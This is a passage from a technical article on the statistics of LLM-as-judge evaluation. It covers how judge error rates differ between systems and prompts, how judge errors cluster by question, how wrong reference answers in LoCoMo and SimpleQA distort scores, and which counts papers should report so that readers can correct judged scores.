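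Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma's correct biology answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because J for Gemma was close to zero. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overstated its lead by about nine or ten points, probably because it gave a weak judge little weight and relied mostly on the labeled third of the questions, where Gemma's lead may have been larger by chance.

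These judges received the question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, but no reference answer. They had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler compared their verdicts with whether the model had chosen the right letter. A model can choose the right letter after faulty reasoning, so some apparent false rejections may have been reasonable. The J values in the table are therefore a poor guide to judging with a reference answer, for which the LoCoMo check by Shu and colleagues gives a J of about 0.80.

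However, a judge's error rates can also differ between systems when the judge has a reference answer. In the LoCoMo comparison where correcting false rejections put a simpler method ahead of NanoMemory, the experts' labels imply that the judge's sensitivity was about 89% on the simpler method's answers and 94% on NanoMemory's. Using the NanoMemory rates for both systems would raise the simpler method's score to only 0.70 instead of 0.74, and NanoMemory would stay ahead at 0.72.

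The same problem arises when researchers compare prompts instead of systems. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists and used an automatic grader to find unsupported claims. The grader had an overall F1 of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. Based on the grader's labels, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral follow-up. When a second language model checked the same cases, the increase fell to 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. No person labeled these answers, so the study shows that the two automatic graders disagreed more on some kinds of prompt than on others, but not which grader was right.

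For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried a Rogan-Gladen correction with 48 labels per prompt. The estimated difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labeling 300 matched cases directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. When two systems are close, researchers may do better to label both systems' answers to the same questions than to use the labels to estimate the judge's error rates.

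### Errors that cluster by question

You can't tell from a corrected average which verdicts were wrong. The average can also look more precise than it is, because the usual confidence interval assumes that verdicts are independent, but judges tend to repeat their mistakes on the same questions.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 210 short answers to science questions, for which the correct verdicts were known in advance. Each answer contained some of the ten claims on a checklist, and similar-sounding sentences replaced many of the missing claims. The model had to decide whether each claim was present, and it returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers. It got 4.72% of those verdicts wrong, accepting 10.4% of the absent claims but rejecting only 0.1% of those present.

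The errors were clustered, with five of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85. Treating the 1,800 verdicts as independent gives a 95% interval for the error rate of about 3.7% to 5.7%. Zhu instead resampled whole questions, which keeps related errors together, and got a wider interval of 2.6% to 6.9%. The 1,800 verdicts therefore estimated the error rate only about as precisely as 375 independent ones would. The task was to check single claims, not whole answers, but errors can also cluster on LoCoMo if a vague reference leads the judge to make the same mistake about every system.

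A wider interval reflects the uncertainty in the average, but the average may still be wrong for some kinds of question. If the judge is lenient about lists and strict about dates, a correction based on its overall error rates will leave list scores too high and date scores too low. It will also favor a system that is weak on lists over one that is weak on dates. Researchers can calibrate each type separately if they have enough labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes estimating the score and the judge's error rates together, within limits set in advance. This method can let the error rates differ between groups of answers.

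### Errors in the reference answers

A judge that follows its instructions can still give a wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. Penfield Labs found 99 errors that affect scoring among LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%, close to the 6.1% that Yu and colleagues found in their smaller sample. In 24 cases, the question attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. In another case, the reference answer names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in a search phrase that the benchmark's creators used to find a picture, and memory systems never receive that phrase.

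Penfield Labs calculates that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6% if the judge always follows the reference and the system never reproduces the reference's errors. A score above that is therefore a reason to check whether the judge is too lenient.

SimpleQA's references are more reliable. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports that a third person answered 1,000 of the benchmark's questions after two others had agreed on the answers. The third person's answer differed in 5.6% of cases. Half of these differences came from mistakes by the grader or the third person, and the other half came from real problems, such as ambiguous questions or conflicting websites. OpenAI therefore estimates an error rate of about 3%. The check would miss any error that all three people copied from the same unreliable source.

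A correction can account for wrong references if the human labelers check the original conversation, but not if they see only the reference. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80%, 6.4% of the references are wrong, and the judge follows the reference every time. If the errors fall evenly across questions, the measured score is 0.80 × 0.936, or 74.9%. Labelers who see only the reference will agree with every verdict, so the judge will appear perfect and the correction will change nothing. If they check the original conversation instead, they will count the rejected correct answers as false rejections and find a sensitivity of 93.6%, which brings the corrected score to 80%.

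Even then, the correction fixes only the average. Repairing or removing the faulty questions is better because it also makes the individual verdicts right. Every system gets the same faulty questions, and many will lose the same points on them, so Penfield Labs slightly overstates the problem when it argues that a 6.4% error rate makes small differences between systems impossible to interpret. But a system whose answers happen to match the benchmark's mistakes gains an advantage, and the 99 faulty questions are more than enough to decide a lead of one or two points.

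### What readers need to apply a correction

*Validating the Comparison*, *Bias and Uncertainty* and the checklist study all ask for error rates that match the claim being made, and a single figure for agreement cannot supply them. A paper that reports judged scores should include:

- the number of answers the judge accepted and the total, with unusable verdicts counted separately
- four counts from the calibration set for each system: correct answers accepted, correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected
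- how the researchers chose the calibration answers, and whether labelers saw the original source or only the reference
- the exact judge model, grading prompt and answering prompt
- the uncorrected score, the corrected score with its method, and an interval that keeps answers to the same question together
- known errors in the reference answers

Publishing the individual verdicts with question numbers would also let readers calculate the paired and clustered intervals themselves. Fiedler recommends that comparisons report the difference in J between the systems, with a confidence interval. A large difference is a reason not to use shared error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead.

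*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports the essential figures briefly. It uses a language model to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews are similar, and gives the model's sensitivity as 61/70 and its specificity as 91/94. It calculates its interval by resampling whole papers, so comments on the same paper stay together. It also states that the calibration set contained no pairs in which both comments came from people, so applying the error rates to such pairs is an untested assumption.

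The counts of false acceptances and false rejections matter more than the agreement rate, as two checks of LoCoMo judges show. Suppose a judge gives a score of 80% and the published error rates apply. Shu and colleagues' counts give a corrected score of about 79%, with an interval of roughly ±6 points for a full LoCoMo run. *EvalMem* reports a higher agreement rate but not the direction of its four disagreements. The corrected score would be about 77% if all four were false acceptances and about 83% if all four were false rejections.
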